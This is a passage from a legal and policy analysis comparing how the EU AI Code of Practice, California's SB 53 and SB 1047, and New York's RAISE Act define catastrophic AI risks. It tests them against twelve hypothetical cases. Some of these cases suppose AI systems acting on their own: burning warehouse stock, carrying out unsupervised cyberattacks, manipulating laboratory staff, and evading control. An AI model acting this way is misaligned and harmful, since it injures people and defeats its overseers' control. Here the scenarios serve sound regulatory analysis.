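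The compulsory list also stops a company from skipping tests for biological weapons because it considers the risk too speculative or a rival's model more dangerous. Readers of the reports can expect every signatory to have examined the same four risks, which is the benefit supporters of SB 53 claim for a common list.

Like California's list, these practical considerations have the drawback of favouring dangers that researchers already know how to test. The search for further risks is supposed to make up for this. The chairs wrote that they wanted "significant flexibility to identify additional risks and sources of risk as they emerge". In the preamble to the third draft, they added that a gap in the Code's measures does not excuse a company from assessing and mitigating systemic risks. Their drafting principles describe a balance between specific commitments and room to adapt as the technology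 changes.

The chairs also had a practical reason to keep the compulsory list short. A joint letter from civil society groups, CDT's *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025), quotes them as wanting to make compliance "as easy as possible" by building on safety frameworks that many companies already used. Signing is voluntary, so a Code that few companies signed might achieve little. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, concluded that the Code could meaningfully improve AI safety if companies adopted it widely.

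This is a good argument for having both a list and a duty to identify further risks, but it doesn't settle which risks belong on the list. In December 2024, the chairs' practical considerations were compatible with listing discrimination, and three months later it was optional.

### The objection that fundamental rights became secondary

Civil society groups had been uneasy about the list from the start. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital rights organisation, was pleased that the first draft's list was not exhaustive. But CDT (2024) complained that the list favoured "theoretical safety risks of unclear likelihood" over current risks to fundamental rights that were already supported by evidence.

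This unease became open opposition after the third draft. The joint letter's signatories, including the Ada Lovelace Institute, ARTICLE 19 and the children's rights group 5Rights, argued that the draft now let companies select risks for themselves instead of investigating them. They also thought existing company frameworks were a poor model, writing that only one of those the chairs had cited was intended to deal meaningfully with human rights and child sexual abuse content.

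The drafters had justified the change by pointing to other laws, including the AI Act's rules for finished AI systems, data protection law and the Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms. CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) finds gaps in each of these laws. The AI Act's main protections for fundamental rights apply to the company that builds a system, such as a recruitment tool, and not to the developer of the underlying model. The builder has to manage only the risks it can reasonably reduce through the tool's design or by providing technical information, and it may be unable to correct a bias that comes from the model. The Digital Services Act requires risk assessments only from platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Data protection law applies to some models, but regulators decide which ones case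 by case.

CDT's analysis is convincing on this point. Other laws may punish discrimination after it happens or require someone further down the supply chain to look for it, but they do not reliably require the model's developer to look for it.

The groups' legal argument is weaker. They argue that a systemic risk need not come from frontier capabilities, because the Act also refers to a model's reach and because Article 51 covers models with an equivalent impact. But Article 51 determines which models fall under the rules. Article 3(65) defines systemic risk, and it requires a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. Under that definition, reach is one way a risk can have a significant impact on the market, but the risk must still be specific to those capabilities. The chairs could not have removed that requirement by redrafting the Code. According to the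 joint letter, representatives of the lawmakers who had negotiated the Act nevertheless sided with the groups and objected to any further narrowing.

CDT also tried to show that discrimination meets the requirement. It cited research on prejudice against African American English, a dialect associated with descendants of enslaved people in the United States. Larger models understood the dialect better but could also be more prejudiced against its speakers. If the pattern holds for today's leading models, discrimination is partly a frontier risk. That might satisfy the looser reading of "specific to", but it doesn't satisfy the strict one, because smaller models show the prejudice too.

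The final text gives the groups part of what they wanted. The law firm Gilbert + Tobin's *EU's General-Purpose AI Code* says it "tries to split the difference". Risks to fundamental rights are one of the five types that every signatory must look for, and the examples include non-discrimination, privacy and abuse material. The entry on harmful manipulation mentions exploitation based on protected characteristics such as race or sex. But a signatory can examine discrimination, find that it is not specific to frontier capabilities and stop assessing it.

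### The objection that the open duty is uncertain and too wide

An open search makes it hard for a company to know when it has searched enough. The five types of risk cover most of public life, and after an accident an official may find it obvious that the company should have listed the risk that caused it. California's statute at least lists the three kinds of model conduct a developer has to examine. One of the chairs' drafting principles was that companies should have "a clear understanding of how to meet Measures", and the search for further risks meets that standard less well than the compulsory list does.

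The AI Office was also concerned about consistency. In a note in the second draft, it wrote that all providers, including those that do not sign the Code, must interpret systemic risk the same way. It therefore suggested that the considerations and lists of risks might ultimately belong in its own guidelines. Without such guidance, two developers with similar models could study the steelworks accident and reach opposite conclusions in good faith.

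The Code does limit the burden. Signatories must match their scrutiny to the size of the risk, and they can share evaluation methods. Most candidate risks will fail the filter, so the company won't have to take them through the expensive stages of evaluation and estimation. Where the appendix is unclear, the signatory must interpret it in good faith, considering the probability and severity of the harm. A company that carefully considered a danger and recorded its reasons for rejecting it would be in a much stronger position than one that never considered it.

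A company that refuses to sign the Code still faces uncertainty, because Article 55 applies to it anyway and provides no list of risks. For companies that fall under the Act, signing is the more predictable choice.

Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly available AI models, criticised the named risks instead. In comments on the first and third drafts, published under the title *EU AI Act*, it argued that the compulsory categories would shut smaller developers and researchers out of the field. It also feared that work on these categories would take resources away from risks with better recent evidence. CDT made a similar complaint about the first draft. Hugging Face preferred regular updates to the Code, so that developers could concentrate on immediate concerns rather than predict the technology years ahead.

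Small companies can ask the AI Office for help with evaluations, but they still have to assess all four specified risks. If the computing threshold comes to cover far more than the most advanced models, as the chairs warned it could, Hugging Face's objection will be much harder to answer.

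## The case for a severity test open to unlisted harms

Under both the EU Code and the state laws, a developer's duty to assess a harm depends partly on how the harm would come about. Under an open severity test, that duty would depend only on how severe the harm would be. A law with such a test might require a developer to assess any foreseeable and material risk that its model will contribute to more than 50 deaths. That requirement would cover the hospital attack, an explosion at a steelworks and dangers that nobody has described yet.

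None of the three texts uses such a test. The nearest attempts are California's SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in September 2024, and the RAISE Act as New York's legislature passed it in June 2025. Both bills used the term "critical harm" but still listed particular pathways.

### SB 1047 and its residual clause

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) defined critical harm as any of four things that a model caused or "materially enabled":

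- mass casualties from a CBRN weapon;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, if the model conducted them or gave "precise instructions" for them;
- the same casualties or damage from a model acting with limited human supervision, if a person doing the same thing would commit a crime that requires intent, recklessness or gross negligence;
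- "Other grave harms to public safety and security that are of comparable severity".

The last item is a residual clause. The bill prohibited developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, so this clause could have kept a model off the market because of an unlisted danger.

The bill put no number on "mass casualties", so a court deciding whether an unlisted harm was comparable would have had only the $500 million figure as a firm reference point.

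Other parts of a definition can also make a residual clause ineffective. An earlier version of the bill covered only harms that would be "significantly more difficult to cause" without the model. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) noted that this version might not cover a robot that stabbed people, because its creator could just as easily have used a knife. The residual clause would not have covered this case either, because the same limit applied to it. The committee replaced the limit with a narrower exclusion for information that was already public.

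### How courts read "other grave harms"

Courts rarely give a phrase like this its widest meaning. Under the principle of *ejusdem generis* ("of the same kind"), they usually read general words at the end of a list as covering only things that resemble the listed items. If a park bans "cars, buses, motorcycles and other vehicles", a judge would probably let a child ride a tricycle there.

The US Supreme Court reasoned this way in *Begay v. United States* (2008). A federal sentencing law listed burglary, arson, extortion and crimes involving explosives, then added any crime that otherwise presented a serious risk of injury. The Court held that this last clause did not cover drunk driving, however dangerous, because an unlisted crime had to resemble the listed ones in kind as well as in degree of risk.

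A developer could likewise have argued that an industrial accident did not belong with the harms listed in SB 1047, which all involve a weapon, an attack or a crime. California's attorney general could have answered that the clause makes severity the basis for comparison, and that the bill's findings refer to "novel threats to public safety and security". For an accident that kills many people, the attorney general's argument looks stronger than the developer's. A manipulated election would be much harder to fit into the clause, because it might kill nobody and is not obviously a matter of public safety.

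The listed items could also have limited the residual clause in another way. In the hospital case, the model lists the systems to attack and the order to attack them in, which probably amounts to "precise instructions". If its help had been vaguer, the state could have relied on the residual clause. The developer would have replied that the legislature required instructions to be precise and cannot have meant the residual clause, two items later, to remove that requirement.

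Commenters on *Guide to SB 1047* disagreed about how broadly a court might read the bill. One was confident that California's Supreme Court would apply the text as written, while another thought the words "other grave harms" would be easy to stretch for political convenience.

### New York's broader class of crimes

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), the version that passed in June, had no residual clause. It was more open than the final law mainly because it covered so many crimes.

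| | SB 1047, as passed in August 2024 | RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Casualties | "Mass casualties", with no number | 100 or more deaths or serious injuries |
| Financial harm | At least $500 million in damage, except for CBRN weapons | At least $1 billion in damages to rights in money or property |
| CBRN weapons | Creation or use | Creation or use |
| Cyberattacks | Conducting one on critical infrastructure, or giving precise instructions | No separate item, but covered as an unsupervised crime |
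| Other conduct | Any crime requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence, with limited human supervision | The same class of crimes, with "no meaningful human intervention" |
| Unlisted harms | Those of comparable severity | None |

The final law narrowed this class to murder, assault, extortion, theft and cyberattacks. It dropped manslaughter, arson, kidnapping and destruction of property.

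Suppose an unsupervised model that schedules trains keeps them running despite repeated warnings about a faulty signal, and 120 people die in a collision. A human controller who did this might be guilty of manslaughter through recklessness, so the June bill would have covered the risk. Under the final wording, the state would have to show that the conduct amounts to assault. That might work in New York, where recklessly injuring someone can be assault, but California generally requires a deliberate act for assault. The two states' nearly identical definitions may therefore differ on whether they cover this case.

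The June bill also counted soliciting a crime, or aiding and abetting one, so it would have covered an unsupervised model that recruited strangers to carry out an attack. The final text mentions neither solicitation nor aiding and abetting. Part of this coverage may survive, because a person who helps with a murder is usually guilty of murder.

The final definition is wider in other respects. It lowers the threshold from 100 people to 51 and covers a model that evades control without committing any crime. It also omits the June version's test for misuse by people, under which harm that a person inflicted counted only if that person's conduct was "reasonably foreseeable as a probable consequence" of what the developer did, and if reasonable precautions could have prevented it. Read strictly, this test could have excluded much of the weapons risk that the sponsors had in mind, because a developer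 can foresee that terrorists might use its model without thinking it probable.

### The argument for leaving the pathways open

The case for an open test starts from the victims, since deaths in a train collision are as bad as deaths in a massacre.

This argument shows that the harm matters, but someone other than the developer may be better placed to prevent it, as the railway is when it knows its own signals. The California Chamber of Commerce's *Floor Alert* (2024) compared SB 1047 to making the designers of powerful engines guarantee that nobody would ever build a dangerous car around one. The comparison exaggerates, because the bill required reasonable care and not a guarantee, but it raises a fair question about who should be responsible. An open test works best for flaws that only the developer can find, such as a tendency to discount alarms that is present in every customer's copy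 of the model.

A stronger argument is that lawmakers don't know what harms future models might cause. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described the models covered by SB 1047 as "so advanced that they are not yet known to exist", so any list of what they might do was partly guesswork. The committee quoted a warning from the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, that it is hard to predict what new systems will be able to do and that waiting for concrete harm would almost certainly mean regulating too late. It also quoted federal guidance that traces AI risks to how a system interacts with its operators, its social setting and other AI systems. These interactions can combine in too many ways for a statute to list them all.

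Developers cannot foresee everything either, but under a duty of reasonable care they would not be liable for missing a danger nobody could have known about. An open test would matter most after a developer has noticed a new danger and before the legislature has listed it. That period could last years, even if the developer's own staff have written a memo about the danger.

### Vagueness

Opponents called both bills vague, but they mostly objected to words other than the open-ended ones. Andreessen Horowitz (2024), a venture capital firm with investments in nearly 100 AI companies, wrote that SB 1047 was "rife with ambiguities", citing the definition of artificial intelligence and the phrase "reasonable assurance". Reason Foundation's *New York’s RAISE Act expands executive power over AI* said New York's bill never explained what makes a risk "unreasonable". *California’s Proposed AI Safety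 Law Puts Developers at Risk* warned of "a huge gray zone" around the reporting requirements.

A closed list does not cure this kind of vagueness, as the undefined terms in the final state laws show.

The Chamber of Commerce objected that the definition of critical harm was broad enough to include automated phishing campaigns, which use fake messages to trick people into giving up passwords or money. The definition would have covered only campaigns that caused mass casualties or half a billion dollars in damage. Those campaigns would also have fallen under the item on unsupervised crimes, so deleting the residual clause would not have answered the objection.

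The constitutional version of the argument, which Andreessen Horowitz raised, is that courts may strike down vague laws, especially those with criminal penalties. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down as too vague the sentencing clause it had interpreted in *Begay*. Judges had to imagine a typical version of each crime, estimate its risk and decide how much risk was enough, and they could not do so consistently.

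SB 1047 was less vulnerable to a vagueness challenge than this suggests. *Johnson* concerned prison terms, and courts tolerate more vagueness in civil laws. When Andreessen Horowitz wrote its letter, the bill would have required company officers to certify their risk assessments under penalty of perjury, but the legislature amended that provision before passing the bill. The Court also accepted that laws may apply a general standard of risk to real events. But a developer assessing a model before release has no real event to assess and must imagine one, much as judges did in *Johnson*.

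A vague definition also matters less when the consequences of misreading it are smaller. The June version of the RAISE Act would have barred the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The final laws contain no such ban and set lower penalties. An open definition would therefore cause fewer problems under the current laws than under the bills that came closest to having one.

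### Harms that appear only at scale

Some harms are hard to detect in any single use of a model. Suppose people have a billion medical conversations with a model in a year, and one in ten million leads to a death because the advice is subtly wrong. That would be 100 deaths. If testers run *n* conversations and see no fatal error, they can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below 3/*n*. To rule out a rate of one in ten million, they would need about 30 million conversations without a fatal error, and would also need to know which wrong answers a patient would follow.

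Other harms depend on how people use the model. A bank's model may perform well in every test and still help cause a crash if other banks use the same model and all sell at once. No developer can fully reproduce those conditions in a laboratory.

Opponents of SB 1047 made a broader version of this objection. *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA*, from the trade group Chamber of Progress, argued that an earlier draft forced developers "to imagine every conceivable negative outcome". Researchers at Caltech called it virtually impossible to show that every use of a model was safe. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* agreed that nobody could meet such a standard and that discovering everything a frontier model can do is difficult. But the Brookings piece pointed out that the bill required only "reasonable assurance" and expressly not certainty.

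A developer can also assess a risk without measuring it in advance. It can estimate how many people will rely on medical answers, have doctors review a sample, and watch for injuries after release, as drug companies do when a side effect is too rare for a clinical trial to detect. These methods would satisfy a duty to assess, but they give much weaker support to a ban on release, because the developer or a court would have to decide whether a risk was unreasonable when the best estimate might be wrong by a factor of a hundred.

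### The incentive to write boilerplate

Andreessen Horowitz predicted that lawyers would tell companies to list "a litany of risks" to protect themselves, which would make the lists less informative. It cited research on financial reporting by Joost Impink and colleagues, who found that beyond a certain volume, more disclosure was associated with worse decisions by analysts. The firm had an interest in defeating the bill, and the research is about the quantity of disclosure, not open definitions. Still, the risk sections of companies' annual reports make the prediction believable.

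Companies write boilerplate when mentioning a risk is easy and leaving it out could have serious consequences. Both bills made mentioning a risk more work, so a developer could not deal with a danger in one vague sentence. SB 1047 required protocols detailed enough for an outsider to tell whether the developer had followed them. The June RAISE Act required developers to keep enough information about their tests for third parties to replicate them.

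If every risk that a company mentions leads to months of testing, its lawyers will advise it to mention as few as possible. Signatories of the EU Code already have a reason to reject doubtful risks. A sensible compromise would be to require a short, specific explanation for each plausible risk and full testing only for the most serious.

### When a rule is cheaper than a standard

Legal theorists have long compared precise rules with open standards. Louis Kaplow, an economist and law professor at Harvard, set out the costs of each in *Rules Versus Standards* (1992). A speed limit of 55 miles per hour is a rule because lawmakers set the limit before anyone drives, whereas a ban on driving at an unreasonable speed is a standard because a court decides afterwards what was unreasonable.

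Rules take more work to write than standards, but standards take more work each time a driver, lawyer or judge has to figure out what they require. In a simplified model, if a rule takes *D* more work to write and *s* less work each time someone applies it, it saves work overall once people have applied it more than *D*/*s* times. Rules therefore suit frequent, similar cases, and standards suit rare, varied ones.

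Every frontier developer has to consider biological weapons at every major release, so it makes sense to specify that duty once. A danger peculiar to one unusual model may never recur, so drafting a rule for it would waste effort. Drafters cannot write a rule at all for a danger that nobody has identified.

Catastrophes complicate the comparison because a court gives a standard its content after something has gone wrong, and the first case under an open severity test might arrive only after dozens of deaths. A regulator can shorten the wait by publishing guidance, which gradually makes the standard more like a rule. New York's new office could publish such guidance if the statute gave it an open definition to interpret.

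By Kaplow's reasoning, lawmakers should list the dangers they understand and use a standard for the rest, roughly as SB 1047 did. The same reasoning suggests that frontier developers are better suited to a standard than most regulated parties, because they are few, they know their models better than any legislator does, and the largest can afford good lawyers. Andreessen Horowitz objected that start-ups cannot afford them, but the $500 million revenue test in the current state laws would address most of that concern.

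### Why the broader wording disappeared

Explaining his veto of SB 1047, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public "a false sense of security" if smaller ones proved just as dangerous. He also criticised it for ignoring whether a model was used in a high-risk setting and for lacking an empirical analysis of where AI was heading. He did not mention the bill's definition of critical harm.

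His message partly supports both sides of the argument about open definitions. He mentioned with approval more than a dozen bills on "specific, known risks" that he had signed in the previous month. But he wrote that any framework "needs to keep pace with the technology itself", which is a good reason to have a residual clause.

In *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, Zvi did not believe Newsom's stated reasons for the veto. He argued that a more comprehensive bill would have been even more likely to fail, and attributed the veto to some mixture of concern for industry, lobbying and presidential ambition. This is a commentator's inference, and it concerns the bill as a whole.

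Wiener left out a residual clause later, when he wrote SB 53, and the July 2025 draft already lacked one. A plausible guess is that he did so because Newsom had asked for a law based on evidence, and nobody can produce evidence about a danger that nobody has identified. Wiener may also have wanted to give opponents less to attack, though this is also a guess.

New York's RAISE Act was aligned with California's SB 53 to answer Governor Hochul's complaint that the bill was not specific enough, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* says she reportedly threatened to veto the bill or replace its entire text with California's. Berman and Oberfield write that technology companies pressed their views aggressively and led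 her to temper the bill. Tech:NYC, an industry group, welcomed the result in its *Statement Following the Signing of the RAISE Act* (2025) as a step towards "reducing patchwork policy".

These accounts explain why New York adopted California's text, but not why it gave up the wider class of crimes. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) names two major provisions that the sponsors lost, one that used computing costs to decide which companies the law covers and one that banned the release of unsafe models. It does not mention the crimes. New York probably took on the four named crimes along with the rest of California's text, without anyone having to argue that developers should be free to ignore other crimes, such as manslaughter.

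## Which harm pathways each text reaches: twelve worked cases

Testing every text against the same cases is fairer, because people who argue for a way of drafting tend to pick examples that suit it. It also makes it easier to see which words leave a case out.

The table below applies four texts to twelve hypothetical cases: the EU Code, the definition that SB 53 shares with the final RAISE Act, the RAISE Act as New York's legislature passed it in June 2025, and SB 1047. SB 53 and the final RAISE Act have one column because their definitions are "identical", according to Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026).

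All twelve cases involve the same developer, which has signed the Code and is large enough for all four texts to apply. It can foresee the harm, its model contributes materially to that harm, and no public source offers the same help as the model. The numbers are the developer's best estimates before release, since that is when it has to decide what to assess. SB 1047 put no figure on "mass casualties", so 60 deaths are assumed to be enough.

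"Must be assessed" means the ordinary reading of the text covers the case. "Outside" means the case fails at least one condition on that reading. "Depends on the developer's judgement" means the developer could defend either answer, because the text leaves the decision to the developer or its wording supports two readings. No court has ruled on any of these definitions, so every entry is an interpretation, and another reader could easily decide a few of them differently.

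| Case | EU Code | SB 53 and final RAISE Act | RAISE Act, June 2025 | SB 1047 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert help with a biological weapon, 200 dead | Must be assessed | Must be assessed | Must be assessed | Must be assessed |
| Unsupervised cyberattack, $1.4 billion lost | Must be assessed | Must be assessed | Must be assessed | Must be assessed |
| Human-directed cyberattack on hospitals, 80 dead | Must be assessed | Outside | Outside | Must be assessed |
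| Unsupervised arson, $1.2 billion lost, nobody hurt | Depends on the developer's judgement | Outside | Must be assessed | Must be assessed |
| Control error in a power grid, 60 dead | Depends on the developer's judgement | Outside | Outside | Depends on the developer's judgement |
| Expert help with conventional explosives, 70 dead | Depends on the developer's judgement | Outside | Outside | Depends on the developer's judgement |
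| Ten unsupervised cyberattacks on clinics, 20 dead in each | Must be assessed | Outside | Must be assessed | Must be assessed |
| Manipulation of a national election | Must be assessed | Outside | Outside | Outside |
| Market crash that destroys only equity value | Depends on the developer's judgement | Outside | Outside | Outside |
| Bloodless seizure of political power | Depends on the developer's judgement | Outside | Outside | Depends on the developer's judgement |
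| Manipulation of laboratory staff, pathogen release, 120 dead | Must be assessed | Depends on the developer's judgement | Depends on the developer's judgement | Must be assessed |
| Evasion of control without harm | Must be assessed | Outside | Outside | Outside |

Of the twelve cases, the Code requires an assessment in seven and leaves five to the developer's judgement. The current state definition requires an assessment in two, leaves one open and excludes nine. The June 2025 RAISE Act requires an assessment in four, leaves one open and excludes seven. SB 1047 requires an assessment in six, leaves three open and excludes three.

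These totals depend heavily on the choice of cases, so they should not be treated as scores. Four of the twelve cases involve no deaths and no property damage that counts under the state laws, so the state definition could not cover them. The state total would rise from two to six if those four were replaced with an unsupervised poisoning that kills 60 people, a $2 billion theft, a $2 billion extortion and an escape from control that kills 60.

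Each case also counts equally, however likely it is. If biological attacks accounted for more expected deaths than the other eleven pathways combined, a law that covered only those attacks would score one out of twelve but still address most of the danger.

### The cases that every text covers

All four texts cover the biological weapon and the unsupervised cyberattack, though the June RAISE Act needs a charitable reading to cover the weapon. A strict reading of its "probable consequence" test for harm that people inflict could exclude terrorist attacks. But people carry out almost every attack with a biological weapon, so that reading would leave the bill's item on weapons with almost nothing to cover, a result courts try to avoid. The New York State Senate's text also required developers to describe how they would test whether a model "could be misused" in a way that increased the risk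 of critical harm, which would make little sense if the bill excluded the most obvious kind of misuse.

In the unsupervised attack, a model wipes a payment company's records and wrecks its equipment, which costs $1.4 billion to replace. If most of the loss were instead sales that shops missed during the outage, the result under SB 53 would be less certain, since lost sales may not count.

### The cyberattack that people direct

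The human-directed case is the hospital attack described earlier, in which people carry out a model's plan and 80 patients die. SB 53 and the final RAISE Act apparently do not require a developer to assess this pathway, although they do require it to assess the attack on the payment company, which hurts nobody.

The relevant item covers cyberattacks and acts that would be one of the four listed crimes if a person did them, but only if the model acts with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". In the statute, this supervision condition comes before both alternatives and describes the conduct, so it applies to each of them. To apply it only to crimes, the drafters would have needed to put it after the mention of cyberattacks. They did something similar in July 2025, when cyberattacks were a separate item with no mention of supervision.

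Other readers have understood the final wording the same way. AI Safety Newsletter's *California’s SB-53 Passes the Legislature* shortens the item to "autonomous cyberattack". The Future of Privacy Forum's explainer refers to "a cyberattack without meaningful human intervention". These are summaries and not legal analysis, but neither suggests that human-directed attacks count.

Even if the supervision condition applied only to crimes, the hospital case might still fall outside the text, because the model has to be "engaging in" the cyberattack and here it only planned one. The final text no longer mentions assistance, so to cover the case a court would have to treat planning an attack as engaging in it.

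#### The case for a broader reading

California's attorney general could argue that this result defeats the purpose of the law. In the findings in AGORA's copy of SB 53, the legislature expresses concern about catastrophic risks "from both malicious uses and malfunctions" and gives "artificial intelligence-enabled hacking" as an example. That phrase naturally describes people who hack with a model's help. The Act also instructs courts to construe it liberally to achieve its purposes.

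The definition's wording could support this argument if "meaningful" oversight is read as supervision by someone who is trying to keep the model from doing harm. On that reading, a criminal who approves every step of an attack provides no meaningful oversight.

This argument is reasonable, and background material from the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection gives it some support. The committee's September analysis warned that malicious groups, some of them state-sponsored, could use AI in large attacks on infrastructure such as power grids.

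The narrow reading still looks stronger. The definition also refers to "intervention", and a criminal who chooses the targets intervenes. The finding about hacking also fits the narrow reading, because a person can start an attack with malicious intent and then leave the model to carry it out alone. The drafting history is probably the strongest argument for it, because a court that read assistance back in would restore what legislators had removed.

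The broader reading is even weaker in New York, because the corresponding finding in the New York State Legislature's amendment mentions concern about catastrophic risks but not malicious uses or hacking. Two courts could therefore reach different results from the same definition.

#### How much supervision is enough

The line between the two kinds of attack is also blurred. If an attacker names a hospital network, tells the model to shut it down and leaves the rest to the model, the definition very likely covers the attack. If the attacker instead reads the model's suggestions and runs each command by hand, it very likely does not. If the attacker lets the model work for three days and approves its plan twice, it is unclear whether those approvals count as "meaningful" intervention.

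For the most capable models, the gap is smaller in practice than in law. A model that can break into a network alone can usually help a person do it, so tests of autonomous hacking would reveal much of the same danger. The gap matters most for a model that fails alone but makes a skilled team much faster. A developer could test such a model for autonomous attacks, find that it fell below the threshold and stop testing. The safeguards also differ, because limits on what a model may do unattended would not stop it from answering a hacker's questions.

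The June RAISE Act also excluded the hospital attack. The toll was below its threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries, and even with a higher toll the attack would not have qualified, because people intervened and the relevant condition required the model to act without human intervention. That condition would exclude nothing if it covered only the moment when the model wrote its plan, since every chatbot answer would then count as unsupervised conduct. A lawyer might still argue for that reading because the bill counted aiding and abetting a crime, and nobody intervened while the model was writing.

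SB 1047 explicitly covered the case, because it included a model "providing precise instructions" for a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. The bill defined infrastructure as critical if losing it would have a debilitating effect on public health, among other things, so a hospital network probably qualifies. The Code also covers the case, because its entry on cyber offence includes help for human attackers.

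### Ten attacks that kill 20 people each

An unsupervised model attacks ten small clinics over four months. Each clinic has about 25 patients who depend on machines to stay alive, and each attack kills 20 of them. The total is 200 deaths, four times the figure in the state definition.

The conduct is on the list and is unsupervised. The definition excludes this case only because it requires the deaths to arise from "a single incident", and no attack here can harm more than 25 patients. A developer would have to assess an attack on one large hospital that killed 51 people.

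The attorney general could argue that one model carrying out one plan is a single incident, however long it takes. That would be convincing if the ten attacks happened within the same minute, but spread over four months they look like ten incidents. The deletion of "scheme, or course of conduct" from the July draft makes the argument harder to sustain. The same problem arises with financial losses, since ten unrelated thefts of $150 million each total $1.5 billion, but none reaches the threshold.

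The size of the clinics matters because a developer assesses pathways without knowing the exact death toll in advance. If one of the attacks might foreseeably kill 60 people, the developer has to assess that kind of attack, including smaller ones. The single-incident rule therefore excludes a pathway only if something limits the harm from each incident. A wrong dose of medicine usually kills one patient, and a bus crash can kill only people on or near the bus, although software can repeat such harms thousands of times.

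None of the other texts has this limit. SB 1047 expressly counted a "series of cyberattacks" on critical infrastructure, and its item on unsupervised crimes would cover the clinics if they were too small to count as critical. The June RAISE Act counted total deaths, regardless of how many incidents caused them. The Code has no casualty figure, but signatories must assess cyber offence, and repeated attacks on weakly protected targets would be an obvious scenario to include.

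### Fire, error and explosives

Three more cases meet the state laws' severity threshold but fall outside the definition because the model's conduct is not on their list of covered conduct. These cases are probably the clearest examples of how much that list narrows the definition.

In the arson case, a company puts a model in charge of its warehouses. The model's instructions count unsold stock as a cost, and the model overheats batteries to burn the stock. The fire destroys $1.2 billion of goods, many belonging to other firms, but nobody is in the buildings. A person who did this would be guilty of arson, which the final list of crimes omits. Both earlier bills covered arson because they included any crime that requires intent, recklessness or gross negligence.

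Small changes to the facts would bring the fire within the state definition. If the model had hacked into the alarm system first, the state could call the incident a cyberattack. If it had hidden the fire from its owner or ignored an order to stop, it would arguably have evaded its user's control. If 60 people had been inside and the model had known it, the conduct would probably have amounted to murder. The omission of arson therefore matters mainly when a fire destroys property without killing anyone, though the victims' losses are the same whether or not the model hacked the alarm.

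The Code's result is uncertain. Its entry on loss of control covers people losing the ability to "reliably direct" a model, and the owner did not want the stock burned. A signatory could reasonably include such a fire in its scenarios. It could also argue that the owner was able to switch the model off at any time, treat the fire as a reliability problem and put it through the filter for further risks. The bill that Newsom vetoed and the original RAISE Act give a firmer answer in this case.

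In the power grid case, a model misreads demand during a heatwave and cuts electricity to the wrong districts for nine hours, and sixty people die from the heat. The model does not carry out an attack or disobey anyone, and its mistake would not be a crime if a human engineer made it.

The same blackout with the same 60 deaths could have other causes, and each gets a different treatment:

- If an unsupervised model attacks the grid, the Code and the current state definition both require an assessment.
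- If people attack the grid with a model's help, the Code requires one and the state definition probably does not.
- If the model makes an honest mistake, the state definition does not require one, and the Code leaves it to the signatory to decide whether the risk is systemic.

Critical infrastructure is among the Code's examples of further risks, so a signatory could hardly overlook the grid. It could still reject the risk by arguing, as in the steelworks example, that weaker models would make the same mistake more often. Under SB 1047, the case would have had to fall under the residual clause for "other grave harms". Sixty deaths in a blackout look comparable in severity to the listed harms, but a developer could reply that the bill's item on unsupervised conduct excludes ordinary mistakes, so the residual clause should not be read to cover them.

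In the explosives case, a model gives a group expert help in building a truck bomb, and 70 people die. Whether the case is covered depends on the type of weapon. Explosives are chemicals, but in ordinary usage a chemical weapon is one that poisons people. SB 53 doesn't define the term, and nothing in it suggests a wider meaning. If the group added radioactive material to the truck, the state definition would very likely cover the case, even if the blast caused all 70 deaths.

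Under the Code, the bomb is a candidate for the list of further risks. The appendix on sources of risk mentions CBRN capabilities together with "other such weapon acquisition or proliferation capabilities", which might include help with explosives. But a single bomb may not have a significant impact on the EU market, and older models could probably give similar help, so most signatories would have a good argument for rejecting it. Under SB 1047, coverage again depends on the residual clause. The legislature named four kinds of weapon, which could imply that it left out the rest on purpose, but the clause could also exist to cover such omissions.

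If the state laws kept their severity threshold but dropped the list of conduct, they would also require an assessment for the fire, the blackout, the bomb and the hospital attack, and for the laboratory case, where the present result is uncertain. The state total would rise from two to seven. The Code also reaches seven cases, but it includes the clinics, the election and the harmless escape instead of the fire, the blackout and the bomb.

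### Harms without deaths or damaged property

Dropping the list of conduct would not help with four of the cases, because they cause no harm that the state laws measure.

In the election case, a foreign government uses a model to write private messages to six million voters and changes the result. The Code requires signatories to assess this under harmful manipulation, which includes targeting "large populations". The case involves no deaths or property loss that would count under the state laws. Even if riots followed and 60 people died, the developer could point out that persuading voters is not among the conduct those laws list.

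SB 1047's residual clause, as explained earlier, is a poor fit for a manipulated election that kills nobody.

The market crash does not qualify, for similar reasons. Many trading firms build on the same model, their programs all sell at once, and shareholders lose $900 billion. Both current state laws exclude lost equity value from property damage. The June RAISE Act had no such exclusion, so the loss might have counted as damage to "rights in money or property", but selling shares in a panic is not a crime. SB 1047's definition of critical infrastructure mentioned "economic security" separately from public health and safety, which suggests that the bill's residual clause left out economic harm deliberately.

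In the political case, a dozen officials use a model to do the work of thousands of civil servants who would have refused to cooperate. They suspend the legislature and take control of the country without killing anyone. The Code's examples include concentration of power, which covers this case, and economic security, which covers the crash. Either risk can still fail the filter.

The crash and the seizure of power would probably fail different parts of the filter. The crash would plainly affect the EU market and spread from one firm to the next, but simple trading programs can also sell in unison, so the risk may not be specific to advanced capabilities. The seizure of power would require a very capable model to replace so many officials, but one group's secret use of that model may not spread "at scale across the value chain". A signatory that took the filter literally could reject both,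 although they are two of the most serious harms in the table.

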